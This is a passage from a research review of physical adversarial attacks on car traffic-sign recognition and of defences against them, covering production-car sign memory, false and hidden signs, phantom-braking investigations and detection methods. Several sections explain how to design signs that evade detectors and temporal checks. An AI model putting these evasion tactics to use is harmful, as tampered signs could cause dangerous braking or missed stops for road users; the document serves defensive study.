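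Other recent tests cover only part of the problem. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes patches that made four end-to-end planners fail on a recorded drive, mostly by causing frontal collisions, but the patches did not target road signs. *ReasonBreak* (2026) covers simulated drives with two newer models that reason in words, Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, but the attacks changed the models' text input, not the images. *PhysPatch* (2025) describes patches meant to make general vision-language models report a stop sign, but the models were given single photographs and did not control a car.

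If an end-to-end model really processes each frame separately, a sign that it reads correctly from far away but misreads up close should be more dangerous to it than to the modular car with a two-second track. The model might start to brake for the stop sign, then release the brakes as soon as its reading changed. A model trained on video could learn to keep braking, because real stop signs also leave the picture before a car has stopped, but it could equally learn to rely on the latest and sharpest view.

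## Production cars that remember the signs they have read

In the simulations, the software forgot a stop sign within about two seconds of the last detection. Many production cars remember signs for much longer. Some of the researchers behind the SysAdv signs discovered this in 2024, after they tried published attacks on four cars and most of the attacks failed. This memory makes it hard to hide a real sign from a car and easy to plant a false one, so it affects what a sign that changes class with distance could do.

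### Thirty combinations on four cars

For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they don't name. All were from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they made their patterns using two research detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped the patterns would also work on the cars.

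The researchers tried three hiding attacks: RP2, the stickers by Zhao and colleagues, and FTE. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs. Three attacks, two detectors and these five sign-reading functions made 30 combinations. For each combination, the researchers drove the car towards the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 m away. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to display a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit as the car passed it. The cars displayed every clean sign.

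The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6% against models the patterns were not made for. FTE had fooled an unnamed production car in its own paper but failed on all four of these cars.

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the older figures mostly count video frames and the new one counts whole approaches. Three runs are also too few to judge an attack that works only sometimes. An attack that succeeded in a third of approaches would fail all three runs 30% of the time. But the two successes are striking, since the same attacks had transferred to research models less than half the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the car to avoid false alarms,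 or that its model may be behind current research.

### A sign shown for one second

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers parked each car and showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had been. If the car still remembered the sign, a stop sign symbol would disappear from the dashboard at that place, while a speed limit would appear.

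Three of the four cars remembered the sign in every trial, even when they had seen it for one second and it had been gone for a minute. A tracker typically keeps a missing object for three seconds at most. Wang and colleagues concluded that these cars use spatial memorisation, storing each sign with its position until they have passed it. The cars could not have taken them from a map, because the researchers had put the signs up on a car park roof for the test.

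The cars remember signs so that they can display a new speed limit where it takes effect, which is from the sign onwards. They displayed the limit only when they were halfway past the sign, by which time a forward-facing camera can no longer see it.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. The fourth car forgot the stop sign within 20 seconds in every trial, yet none of the six attacked stop signs fooled it. Two of the attacks did fool another car, and that car had a memory. Wang and colleagues call memory only one potential major factor. The other likely factor is that the patterns transferred badly to the cars' models.

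The low speed helped the cars too. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. A hiding attack that fails for one of those 22 seconds might well succeed at normal speed.

### Why a false sign is easier than a hidden one

Suppose that a car takes 20 readings of a sign and remembers the sign if any one of them finds it. If an attack fools each reading with probability p, independently of the others, then

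chance of hiding a real sign = p²⁰

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰

| Readings fooled | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | almost always |
| 90% | 12% | almost always |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | almost always |
| 10% | almost never | 88% |

So an attack that fools the car on one reading in ten would usually make it register a false sign, but an attack that fools it on nine in ten would usually fail to hide a real one.

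Real readings are not independent because consecutive frames look nearly the same, which also applied to the missed frames in the simulations. If the 20 readings came in four groups of five, with identical results within each group, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding a sign from each reading would hide it from all 20 readings 66% of the time. An attack with a 10% chance of making a sign appear in each reading would succeed at least once 34% of the time. Correlation therefore narrows the gap between the two success rates. Software that waits for several matching readings before it stores a sign would also ignore many isolated errors.

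Wang and colleagues allow for this by counting stretches of road instead of frames. Let d be the distance at which the car first detects a clean sign, v its speed, and t the shortest time in which it can store a sign. The approach then offers m = d/(v·t) chances to store it. If the researchers measured success rates f₁ to fₙ in n equal parts of the approach, their two estimates are

SysHA = ( f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ )^(m/n), for hiding

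SysAA = 1 − [ (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₙ) ]^(m/n), for appearing

If an attack always works in one half of the approach and never in the other, the usual average gives it a success rate of 50%. SysHA gives it 0%, because the car reads the real sign in the half where the attack fails. SysAA gives it 100%.

The researchers printed the three hiding attacks, measured them outdoors on research detectors, and applied the formula for speeds of 25 to 35 mph:

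| Hiding attack | Average share of frames fooled | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, on the model it was made for | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, on the model it was made for | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, on the model it was made for | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of the three on six other models | 39.1% | 12.6% |

By the same method, the appearing attack by Zhao and colleagues scored 87.6% on its own model and 64.2% on the others, although it fooled a much smaller share of frames than their hiding attack. Wang and colleagues also compared a nested poster with a plain one, which the original study had not done. The nested design raised the share of frames fooled by about 22 percentage points but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%, so a car with a memory would have accepted the plain poster anyway.

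These estimates depend heavily on t, and the experiment showed only that one second is enough. For a hiding attack that fools 90% of frames everywhere over 30 m, SysHA at 30 mph is 79% if t is one second and about 1% if t is a twentieth of a second. The researchers averaged over this range, so the ranking of the attacks is more reliable than the individual percentages. The formula also treats the chances to store a sign as independent, although those on neighbouring stretches of road are related.

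### If the class changes on the way

Wang and colleagues did not test signs that the car mistakes for other signs. They point out that the result would depend on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory, and nobody seems to have published whether it does in production cars. A distance-dependent sign is designed to give the car two conflicting readings, so its effect would depend largely on how the car handles the second one. The table shows the results under three possible rules.

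| When a second class appears at the same place, the software | "Stop" far, "speed limit" near | "Speed limit" far, "stop" near | "50" far, "80" near |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps the first | Stop sign stays in memory | Stop sign never registers | Limit of 50 |
| replaces it with the latest | Stop sign lost on the way | Stop sign registers late | Limit of 80 |
| keeps both | Both signs in memory | Both, but "stop" comes late | Two conflicting limits |

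Under two of the three rules, a real stop sign is fairly safe once a car has read it correctly from far away, because a short failure to read it later wouldn't matter. If the car misreads the sign from far away, the memory doesn't help, because it has no correct reading to store. It could even make things worse by keeping the wrong reading.

How long a false reading persists also depends on the kind of sign. A false stop sign stays in memory until the car has passed it, so one stored at 60 m lasts much longer than one stored at 15 m. A false speed limit takes effect only after the car passes the sign, and may then stay on the display until the next speed limit sign. An attacker therefore doesn't need to fool the car early to create a false limit.

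But the near class might not last long enough for the car to store it. The toy sign with 25 cycles of stripes changed class at about 21 m, which leaves 1.6 seconds before a car at 30 mph passes it. With the blurrier camera, it changed at 15 m, which leaves 1.1 seconds. Both times are just over the one second that was enough in the memory test. No one has reported testing a shorter display.

In the closest test on a real car, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered speed limit signs so that a classifier would read a different limit. They restricted the changes to shades of grey, which could pass for wear or sun damage. Since they expected fewer than 5% of the signs to fool an unknown car, they displayed about 1,500 on a television, photographed them from 7 m to 15 m away, and ran a second classifier on the photographs. They then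 chose from the signs that had fooled the second classifier in more than 90% of views.

Morgulis and colleagues printed the chosen signs at full size, set them up on a test track, and drove past them for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled the car's sign recognition on almost every lap. The car either displayed the true limit, displayed the attacker's limit, ignored the sign, or stopped recognising signs altogether for about a minute. They counted the last reaction as a success, so the 40% is not purely a rate of wrong limits. It also covers only signs that had already passed a strict selection. Still, the test shows that a production system could consistently read one printed limit as another at normal driving speeds.

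### How stable a false class is during an approach

If the false class keeps changing, the software may store several signs or none. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* has the most direct measurements of this and describes GhostStripe, an attack that shines flickering coloured light on a sign. Most car cameras record the rows of an image one after another, so light that flickers too fast for people to notice leaves coloured stripes in the image. The attack tracks the car and adjusts the flicker so that the stripes keep their place on the sign as it grows larger in the camera's view. A version that targets one chosen class also needs a sensor clamped to the camera's power wire.

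The researchers drove a real car at about 10 km/h towards a real stop sign, with their own camera and sign classifier. They recorded how often the classifier was wrong, how often it gave the main false class, and how much its answers varied within 1.5 seconds. Their measure of variation was the entropy,

H = − sum over classes of p · log p

where p is the share of frames in which the classifier gave each class. An entropy of zero means the same answer in every frame.

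An older attack of this kind, without the timing control, produced a wrong class in 54.5% of frames, but the most common wrong class appeared in only 22.4%. The entropy of the predicted classes averaged 2.55, which is equivalent to about six equally frequent classes if the logarithm is to base 2. The version of GhostStripe that targets a chosen class produced that class in 83.2% of frames on average.

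Even this attack did worse from far away. When the camera first picked up the sign, at about 32 m, the classifier was wrong in 77.6% of frames but gave the attacker's chosen class in only 46.7%. Within 25 m, those rates rose above 97% and 80%. The researchers attribute the difference to weaker light and less distinct stripes at long range. They add that readings close to the sign may matter more, because newer results may overwrite older ones. They didn't test how a car would act on the readings.

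A printed sign can't adjust to an approaching car as GhostStripe does, so its far class would probably be less stable unless it used very coarse shapes. A car that waits for several matching readings before it stores a sign might never store an unstable far class, and the near class would then be the first it stores.

### False signs that production cars accepted

A year after the tests on four cars, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reported a 97% success rate on two production cars from leading brands. The attack, DiffSign, makes a car detect a false sign rather than miss a real one. Its posters look like adverts or street art, with a ghost or a robot in place of the sign's lettering or number.

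An image generator makes the picture from a written description. The search then adjusts the generator's starting noise and part of its text input, which lets it change shapes, colours and objects, whereas older attacks changed one pixel at a time. The adjustments aim to lower two losses. One measures how far a detector's confidence in the target sign falls short of its threshold, and the other measures how poorly the picture matches the description.

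The researchers tested production cars with posters of false 5 km/h and "children crossing" signs. They placed the posters in front of the car or to one side and drove past ten times in each arrangement, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs they moved the car away and made sure it had cleared its memory, so a success could not carry over from the previous run.

Much of the difference between 97% and 6.67% comes from the goal. DiffSign has to fool the car only once per approach, and for a speed limit sign it can do so late. The method also matters. In digital tests on eight detectors, DiffSign posters worked in 82.7% of cases on average, compared with 17.0% for the older poster by Zhao and colleagues. The older poster fooled the detector it was made for in 98.6% of cases but rarely fooled the others. The two studies also used different signs and at least partly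 different test conditions, so it is unclear exactly how much each factor contributes.

People were less easily misled. Of 121 participants, 21% thought the DiffSign pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. The paper reports no control poster for the production cars, such as a similar picture made without the search. A control would have been useful because some cars accept ordinary pictures as signs.

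Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *bAdvertisement* with a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on unit that warns the driver but doesn't control the car. They printed a lottery advert whose winning numbers looked rather like speed limit signs, changed a 35 to a 30, and stuck the advert on the back of another car. The unit reported a limit of 30 km/h, and also a limit of 50 from a number they had not altered. In earlier tests it had accepted signs in the wrong colours and signs projected onto the leaves of a tree.

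Nassi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a stop sign appeared for a split second in an advert on a digital billboard, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. Most real-car tests record only what the dashboard displays, but in that one the car braked. They also mention a Tesla that, without any attacker involved, mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a halt.

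### Unexpected braking in traffic

Official investigations give some idea of what happens when cars brake for things that aren't there. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened one into "phantom braking" in Teslas in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported. The investigation covered 695,000 cars from 2021 and 2022 and about 25,900 reported incidents.

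Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many incidents happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour coincided with Tesla's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates targeting the problem in early 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

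The investigation identified no crashes. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², the same as the gentle braking in the simulations. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, the gap between the cars shrinks by about 10 m, and most gaps on a motorway are longer than that. Tesla drivers also usually pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking, but a driverless car would have nobody to do that. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but stated that closing it did not rule out a defect.

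Unexpected emergency braking has had worse results than the Tesla case. In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded an investigation into about 3 million Hondas. Carrier Management (2024) reported 2,876 complaints, 93 incidents with injuries and 47 crashes. NHTSA (2024) wrote only that the crashes and injuries may relate to the alleged defect. According to NHTSA, a separate analysis of about 295,000 other Hondas began with 475 incidents, three crashes and eight injuries. Emergency systems usually brake harder than cruise control, which may explain the difference, although the agency gathered the figures in different ways.

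Perception can also fail in the opposite direction. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) looked for a technical cause of 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators had already named driver distraction as a primary cause. In footage from a Tesla's front camera, three research detectors recognised a parked car with confidence steadily above 0.9. When its emergency lights flashed, their confidence fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4. The detectors were not Tesla's own, so the result doesn't explain the crashes, but it shows that ordinary light can make a detector's confidence fluctuate as badly as some attacks do.

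No public investigation appears to have traced unexpected braking on the road to a deliberate attack. In its account of the Tesla case, NHTSA mentions shadows, a change of sensors and software fixes, but not road signs. An attack with a printed sign could be hard to recognise afterwards, since the car might record only that it had read a sign. Manufacturers may not be looking for such attacks. When Feldman and colleagues reported their findings, Tesla replied that adversarial changes to a car's surroundings fall outside its bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting security flaws.

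## Checking a reading across resolutions and over time

A sign that changes class with distance gives a car contradictory readings of the same object. Software could look for the contradiction in a single frame by comparing the sign at several resolutions, or during the approach by comparing new readings with earlier ones. Researchers have tested both ideas against other attacks, but apparently not against a sign designed to be read as one chosen class from far away and another up close.

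### Four resolutions in one input

A person recognises an object from a stream of views that vary in distance, blur and angle, while a classifier usually learns from single sharp pictures. Because of this difference, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, trained a classifier on several resolutions of each picture at once.

The pictures were 32 pixels wide. The software makes versions of each picture 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, enlarges them all to the same size, and adds random noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour. The four versions are stacked into one input with three colour channels each, so the network's first layer accepts 12 channels instead of three. Training is otherwise unchanged. Fine changes largely average out in the smaller versions, so an attacker also has to alter the coarse shapes.

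The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small classifier on the output of each layer. When they attacked the network's final answer, the wrong class became probable only in the last few layers, and most earlier layers still gave the right one. The defence can therefore combine the layers' predictions by vote, as it could with separate models.

### How CrossMax counts the votes

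If software simply averages the scores, one badly fooled predictor can decide the result. The CrossMax rule limits its influence:

1. For each predictor, subtract its highest score from all its scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining score for that class from all the scores for it.
3. For each class, take the median over the predictors. When the predictors are layers of one network, take the third-highest score instead.
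4. Choose the class with the highest result.

Here is an invented example with three predictors and a stop sign. An attack has fooled the third predictor completely.

| | Stop | Speed limit | Give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| First predictor | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Second predictor | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Third predictor | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Plain average | 3 | 8.7 | −0.3 |
| All three after step 1 | 0, 0, −20 | −1, −2, 0 | −4, −6, −20 |
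| All three after step 2 | 0, 0, −20 | −1, −2, 0 | 0, −2, −16 |
| Median | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The average gives "speed limit" and CrossMax gives "stop". A plain median would also have given "stop" here, but the subtractions made a large difference in the researchers' tests on ten networks. Against changes of up to 4 out of 255, robust accuracy was 22% with both subtractions, 4% with neither, and 0% with the two in reverse order.

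The main tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and allowed changes of up to 8 out of 255. The last row shows the best model on a public leaderboard. That model used adversarial training, so its training set included attacked pictures with their correct labels.

| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
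|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four resolutions only | 89.2% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
| With votes from the layers | 87.1% | 53.1% | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Three such models together | 90.2% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
| Leaderboard's best | – | 73.7% | – | 42.7% |

The claimed figures were about 72% and 48% without adversarial training, and a little of that training raised them to 78% and 51%. The CIFAR-10 results come from only 128 test pictures, so the standard error on the 72% is about four points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the work as a poster at a 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

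### The second evaluation and the error in it

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, November 2024) argued that the defence mostly hid its weaknesses from the attacks used to test it. Gradient masking means that a model's gradients no longer lead an attacker to adversarial images, although those images still exist. Suppose the score for a wrong class stays at 0 until a perturbation reaches strength 5 and then jumps to 10. At strength 3 the gradient is zero, so a search that follows the gradient stops there and the model appears robust. An attacker who tried strength 5 without relying on the gradient would succeed.

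Zhang and colleagues blamed the defence's randomness and its use of the median to combine predictions. Fresh noise in every run changes the gradient, so a step that helps the attack in one run may harm it in the next. The usual remedy is to average over many runs, as EOT does. In the example above, the median for "speed limit" comes from the first predictor alone, so its gradient contains no information about how to fool the second.

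The first evaluation had used AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, including its version for random models. The suite is fixed, which makes ordinary models easy to compare, but it was not designed for this voting rule. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had checked for gradient masking and thought it very unlikely. Attacks on their model also produced changes that people could recognise as the target class, which looked reassuring.

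Zhang and colleagues at first reported a robust accuracy near zero, but their attack had a bug. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that each round of the attack started from the previous round's altered picture and allowed another change of 8 out of 255. The total change was about 16 after two rounds and could reach 160 after 20, enough to hide the picture behind noise. Zhang and Tramèr, the attack paper's first and last authors, acknowledged the mistake.

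Their corrected version, from February 2025, still reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The initial 62% is lower than the published 72%, probably because they attacked a public demonstration version instead of the three-model ensemble. Fort had measured a preliminary figure above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence that used all 54 layers. That difference matters less than the drop from 48%, which puts the defence well behind the adversarially trained model it had seemed to beat.

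Fort also argued that some of the remaining successful attacks shouldn't count as model errors, because the altered pictures looked like the target class. A lecture audience agreed with the model that an altered house was a road and that an altered sea was a mountain. But the audience judged only two pictures and chose from a short list.

This design is attractive against a distance-dependent sign because the coarse shapes behind the far class keep their own channels even when the car is close. Combining models also seems to make it harder for one perturbation to do several jobs. In his multi-attack experiments, Fort could redirect fewer pictures at once as he averaged more networks, up to ten. From 60 m, though, all four versions contain only coarse shapes, so the design has no finer detail to check a false far class against.

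### Comparing a sign with a shrunken copy

A simpler check keeps the existing classifier. The software crops the image to the sign, makes a blurred and shrunken copy, classifies both versions and raises an alarm if the classifications differ.

The toy sign with 25 cycles of stripes changes from class A to class B as a car approaches, at about 21 m, where the sign is 71 pixels wide. At 10 m it is 150 pixels wide. Shrinking that image to 75 pixels leaves roughly the detail of the view from 20 m, so the classifier labels both the image and the copy B, and there is no alarm. A copy 25 pixels wide resembles the view from 60 m, so the classifier labels it A, and the mismatch triggers the alarm. The copy therefore has to be less than 71 pixels wide. Even then, the alarm can come only after the sign changes class, because before that the classifier labels both images A.

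The alarm also doesn't identify the correct class. The small copy gives the correct class if the sign was made to be misread from close up, and the large picture does if it was made to be misread from afar. A car could obey the stricter of the two readings, but then an attacker could make it stop needlessly by fooling the classifier at only one size.

Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, tested a check of this general form, VisionGuard, on signs with RP2 stickers. It alters the picture's brightness instead of its size. If p and q are the class probabilities for the original and the altered copy, it computes

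J = min( D(p, q), D(q, p) ), where D(p, q) = sum over classes of p · log(p/q)

and raises an alarm if J exceeds a threshold, which was 0.43 for one classifier. With two classes, a fall in the probability of "stop" from 90% to 60% gives a J of 0.23 and no alarm. A fall from 90% to 10% gives 1.76. On the pictures that the researchers used to set the threshold, it caught 80% of attacked signs at the price of false alarms on 19% of clean ones. For a second classifier, trained on German signs, they found a threshold that caught 95% with 4% false alarms.

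They also tested an older check that simplifies the colours and can smooth the picture, which is closer to shrinking it. With clean signs, it raised false alarms on 4% of frames for a give-way sign, 13% for a stop sign and 52% for a speed limit sign. It caught only 34% of frames with an attacked speed limit sign. The false-alarm rate probably varied because smoothing damages digits but leaves a triangle or an octagon recognisable. If so, checking against a shrunken copy would work worst on signs that differ only in their numbers.

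An attacker who knows of the check can exploit this. A coarser pattern could change class when the sign is 30 pixels wide, at 50 m. A copy 40 pixels wide would then agree with the near view for the rest of the approach. A copy 25 pixels wide would disagree, but at that size the classifier may also be unsure of genuine speed-limit signs, so the software has to tolerate some disagreement. The attacker could also design the pattern to make the classifier uncertain about the copy, which keeps J below the threshold. A distance-robust sign passes the check without either method, because the classifier gives it the same wrong class at every size.

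Some earlier defences combined a model's answers on several transformed copies of an image. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested them with attacks designed around the transformations and concluded that they did not provide the expected robustness.

### Comparing a near reading with earlier ones

As the car approaches a sign, its camera captures real distant views, so software can also compare the latest reading with earlier ones the tracker has linked to the same sign. At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, the software would read the toy sign as class A about 28 times between 60 m and 21 m, then start reading it as B. Waiting for three matching readings of B, to avoid reacting to flicker, takes 0.3 seconds. If B is "stop", the braking needed to stop at the sign rises from 4.6 to 5.7 m/s² during that wait.

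A classifier's reading of an ordinary sign can also change as a car approaches. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, used 1,307 series of German sign pictures, each taken as a car approached one sign, and added realistic rain, haze, dirt and blur. Their classifier misread 7.89% of single frames, with fewer errors as the signs grew larger in the picture. If the errors were independent, 56% of ten-frame approaches would contain at least one. Real errors cluster, so the share is lower, but an alarm triggered by every change of class would still go off often.

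A better rule would consider how the reading changes. An unaltered sign's reading should usually go from an uncertain class to a confident one, while a distance-dependent sign is designed to make it go from one confident class to another. The rule could use the four quantities from which Groß and colleagues estimate the risk of error: the share of readings that agree with the current verdict, the number of readings, the number of different classes so far, and the summed confidence of the readings that agree.

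Multiplying the error probabilities of repeated readings is risky because it assumes the errors are independent. If they were, ten readings with a 5% chance of error each would have about a one in ten trillion chance of all being wrong. But the far readings of an attacked sign are all wrong for the same reason, so multiplying would make the software almost certain of the false class just before the reading changed.

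Kaur and colleagues measured what a vote over time adds to VisionGuard. They filmed signs from about 15 m and counted a sign as attacked if at least half of the recent frames had raised an alarm:

| Sign | False alarms, one frame | False alarms, 30 frames | Attacks caught, one frame | Attacks caught, 30 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 12.6% | 9.6% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Speed limit 35 | 14.6% | 4.2% | 95.8% | 97.8% |
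| Give way | 7.4% | 0% | 86.3% | 90.2% |

The 30-frame vote helped in every row of the table. However, 30 frames took one second to film, and the videos lasted 12 seconds on average, so the camera moved at about walking pace. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 m in one second, nearly the whole distance filmed. The attacker also hadn't tried to evade the vote.

The paper includes a condition under which a vote is certain to beat a single frame. If the check is right on a share p of frames, independently, the number of frames must exceed

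2 · ( log 2 − log(1 − p) ) / (2p − 1)²

This condition requires 10 frames for a check that is right 90% of the time and 81 for one that is right 60% of the time. The paper's worked examples give half these numbers, apparently because of a lost factor of two. The condition is cautious, since three independent frames at 90% already give 97% accuracy. However, consecutive frames are not independent.

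Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If 4% of unaltered signs raise an alarm and someone has tampered with one sign in a million, there are about 40,000 false alarms for every real one. An alarm could justify slowing down a little or checking another source, but hardly an emergency stop.

An attacker who expects the system to compare readings over time could design the image to be classified as "no sign" from far away, so that the sign seems to become legible late, as many unaltered signs do. A switch between two classes that camera systems often confuse, such as speed limits of 50 and 80, would also look like the system correcting an ordinary mistake.

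### Other uses of time

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes monitors that raise an alarm when an object keeps appearing and disappearing, and others that learn how labels normally change from frame to frame. The first kind might catch a distance-dependent sign if its label flickers in the few metres around the change, but would miss a sign whose label switched once without flickering.

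Some checks deliberately ignore short errors. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) treats an error as an attack only if it lasts longer than the tracker keeps a missing object. This avoids alarms about errors the tracker can handle. But if the tracker keeps missing objects for two seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 m before the check flags the error. The toy sign changes class only 21 m away, so the car would reach it first.

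PercepGuard checks whether an object's box moves as its class should, and can flag, for example, a "pedestrian" that moves like a car. In an outside comparison on 147 sequences, *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) gave it an F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, of 0.781 out of 1. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that it flagged only 4 of 400 scenes when an attack shifted boxes slightly without changing the class. It would also do little to tell road signs apart, because a stop sign and a speed limit sign on the same post move through the picture in the same way. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) similarly uses motion to find false objects in laser scans.

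A network that takes several frames as input is not automatically safer. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) fooled such detectors by attacking only part of the sequence. After adversarial training, however, one detector withstood the attacks they studied.

### Finding and removing the pattern

Other defences look for the adversarial pattern itself and cover or smooth it before detection. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 of them on 94,000 pictures, using 94 patches and 11 detectors. The patches hid people, not signs. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision, an accuracy score out of 100, was 30.7. These are the results for four of the defences:

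| Defence | Average score | Lowest score | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 s |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.8 s |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s |

A car at 50 km/h travels over 400 m in the 30 seconds that PAD needs, so only the fast methods could run in a moving car. PAD also did worse than many other methods on printed patches, because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. This error is dangerous, and a sign reader could similarly mistake unusual but genuine signs for patches and remove them.

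Patches that look like ordinary pictures were harder to remove. Against one such type, SAC didn't improve the detectors' score. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between these patches and the noisier ones, and attributed the difficulty to the ordinary-looking patches' unfamiliar overall appearance. Retraining existing defences on the new collection raised scores by an average of 15 points.

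When the attacker knew the defence, SAC was easy to bypass but PAD remained fairly effective. LGS, which smooths areas with abrupt changes of colour, can fail if the attacker makes the patch smooth. That would be harder with a distance-dependent sign, because fine detail produces the class it has up close. But LGS would also blur the lettering on genuine signs.

Two of the 11 defences are certified, which means they have a mathematical guarantee as long as the number and size of the patches stay within set limits. An attacker who reprints the whole sign may exceed those limits. In a test with one patch on YOLOv3, the certified defences scored about 69, compared with 87 for NutNet.

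### Braking according to the distance that remains

A car can react better to a late reading instead of repairing it. Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, drove a simulated car at 85 km/h towards stop signs in CARLA. They drew the attacked signs by hand in an image editor, imitating published patterns, and used the one that lowered the detector's confidence most.

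The car originally braked with constant force once its detection confidence for the sign passed a threshold. It stopped about 4 m before a clean sign and 10 m beyond the attacked one. In the first remedy, the car estimates its distance to the sign from the height of the sign's bounding box and computes the deceleration it needs. It then stopped 7 m before the attacked sign. In the second, the car brakes fully when a side camera detects the sign, and it stopped 3 m before the sign.

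Each of these results is a single stopping position, and neither remedy makes the front camera's reading more reliable. In further tests with both remedies, the attack delayed braking by 1 m to 10 m in four settings, but in the fifth the car braked slightly earlier for the attacked sign. In the worst case, braking began 25.6 m away. Stopping in that distance from 85 km/h requires a deceleration of 10.9 m/s², more than the 9.81 m/s² that the study treats as a car's maximum, so the car must have been driving slower than that or passed the sign.

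The drawback is hard braking. Stopping from 85 km/h in 2.7 seconds, a typical time in these tests, requires an average deceleration of 8.7 m/s², and Romano Martinez and colleagues tested with no car following. If the car misread a distance-dependent sign as a stop sign only at close range, the same remedy would make it brake harder.

### Other cameras, other sensors and maps

*AD²*, by Sahu and colleagues, describes an attack detector that compares images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. This suits attacks that interfere with one camera. But all three cameras capture the same pattern on a printed sign from almost the same distance, and two successive frames differ little except when the sign's predicted class changes.

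Cameras with different lenses would be more informative. If both blur by the same number of pixels, the toy sign changes class at 21 m for the camera with a 2,000-pixel focal length and at 49 m for the General Motors camera. At 50 km/h, their readings would differ for about two seconds. The lettering on a genuine sign also becomes legible earlier through the longer lens, so the software would again have to distinguish an attack from a sign that one camera can't yet read.

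Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can confirm that an object stands by the road, but Romano Martinez and colleagues point out that sign reading depends almost entirely on cameras. Radar and lidar are more useful against attacks that create a false pedestrian or hide a real one. Khan and colleagues warn that the software that reconciles the sensors can also be attacked. In their review of 48 studies, they found only a few that attacked such combined systems, and no defences that properly account for consistency between sensors. They also simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser with false lidar signals to create an object that both sensors reported.

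Of these sources, only a map can supply a sign's meaning without reading the sign. In the simulations by Shen and colleagues, a map was enough to prevent the only violations that occurred. A map adds no delay because its information is available before the sign is visible, and it could settle which of two conflicting readings is right. However, the map must be current and the car must know its position, which an attacker may be able to falsify with fake GPS signals. A car that ignores signs missing from the map will drive past a temporary stop sign at roadworks, while a car that obeys them can still be fooled by a false sign that someone has planted.
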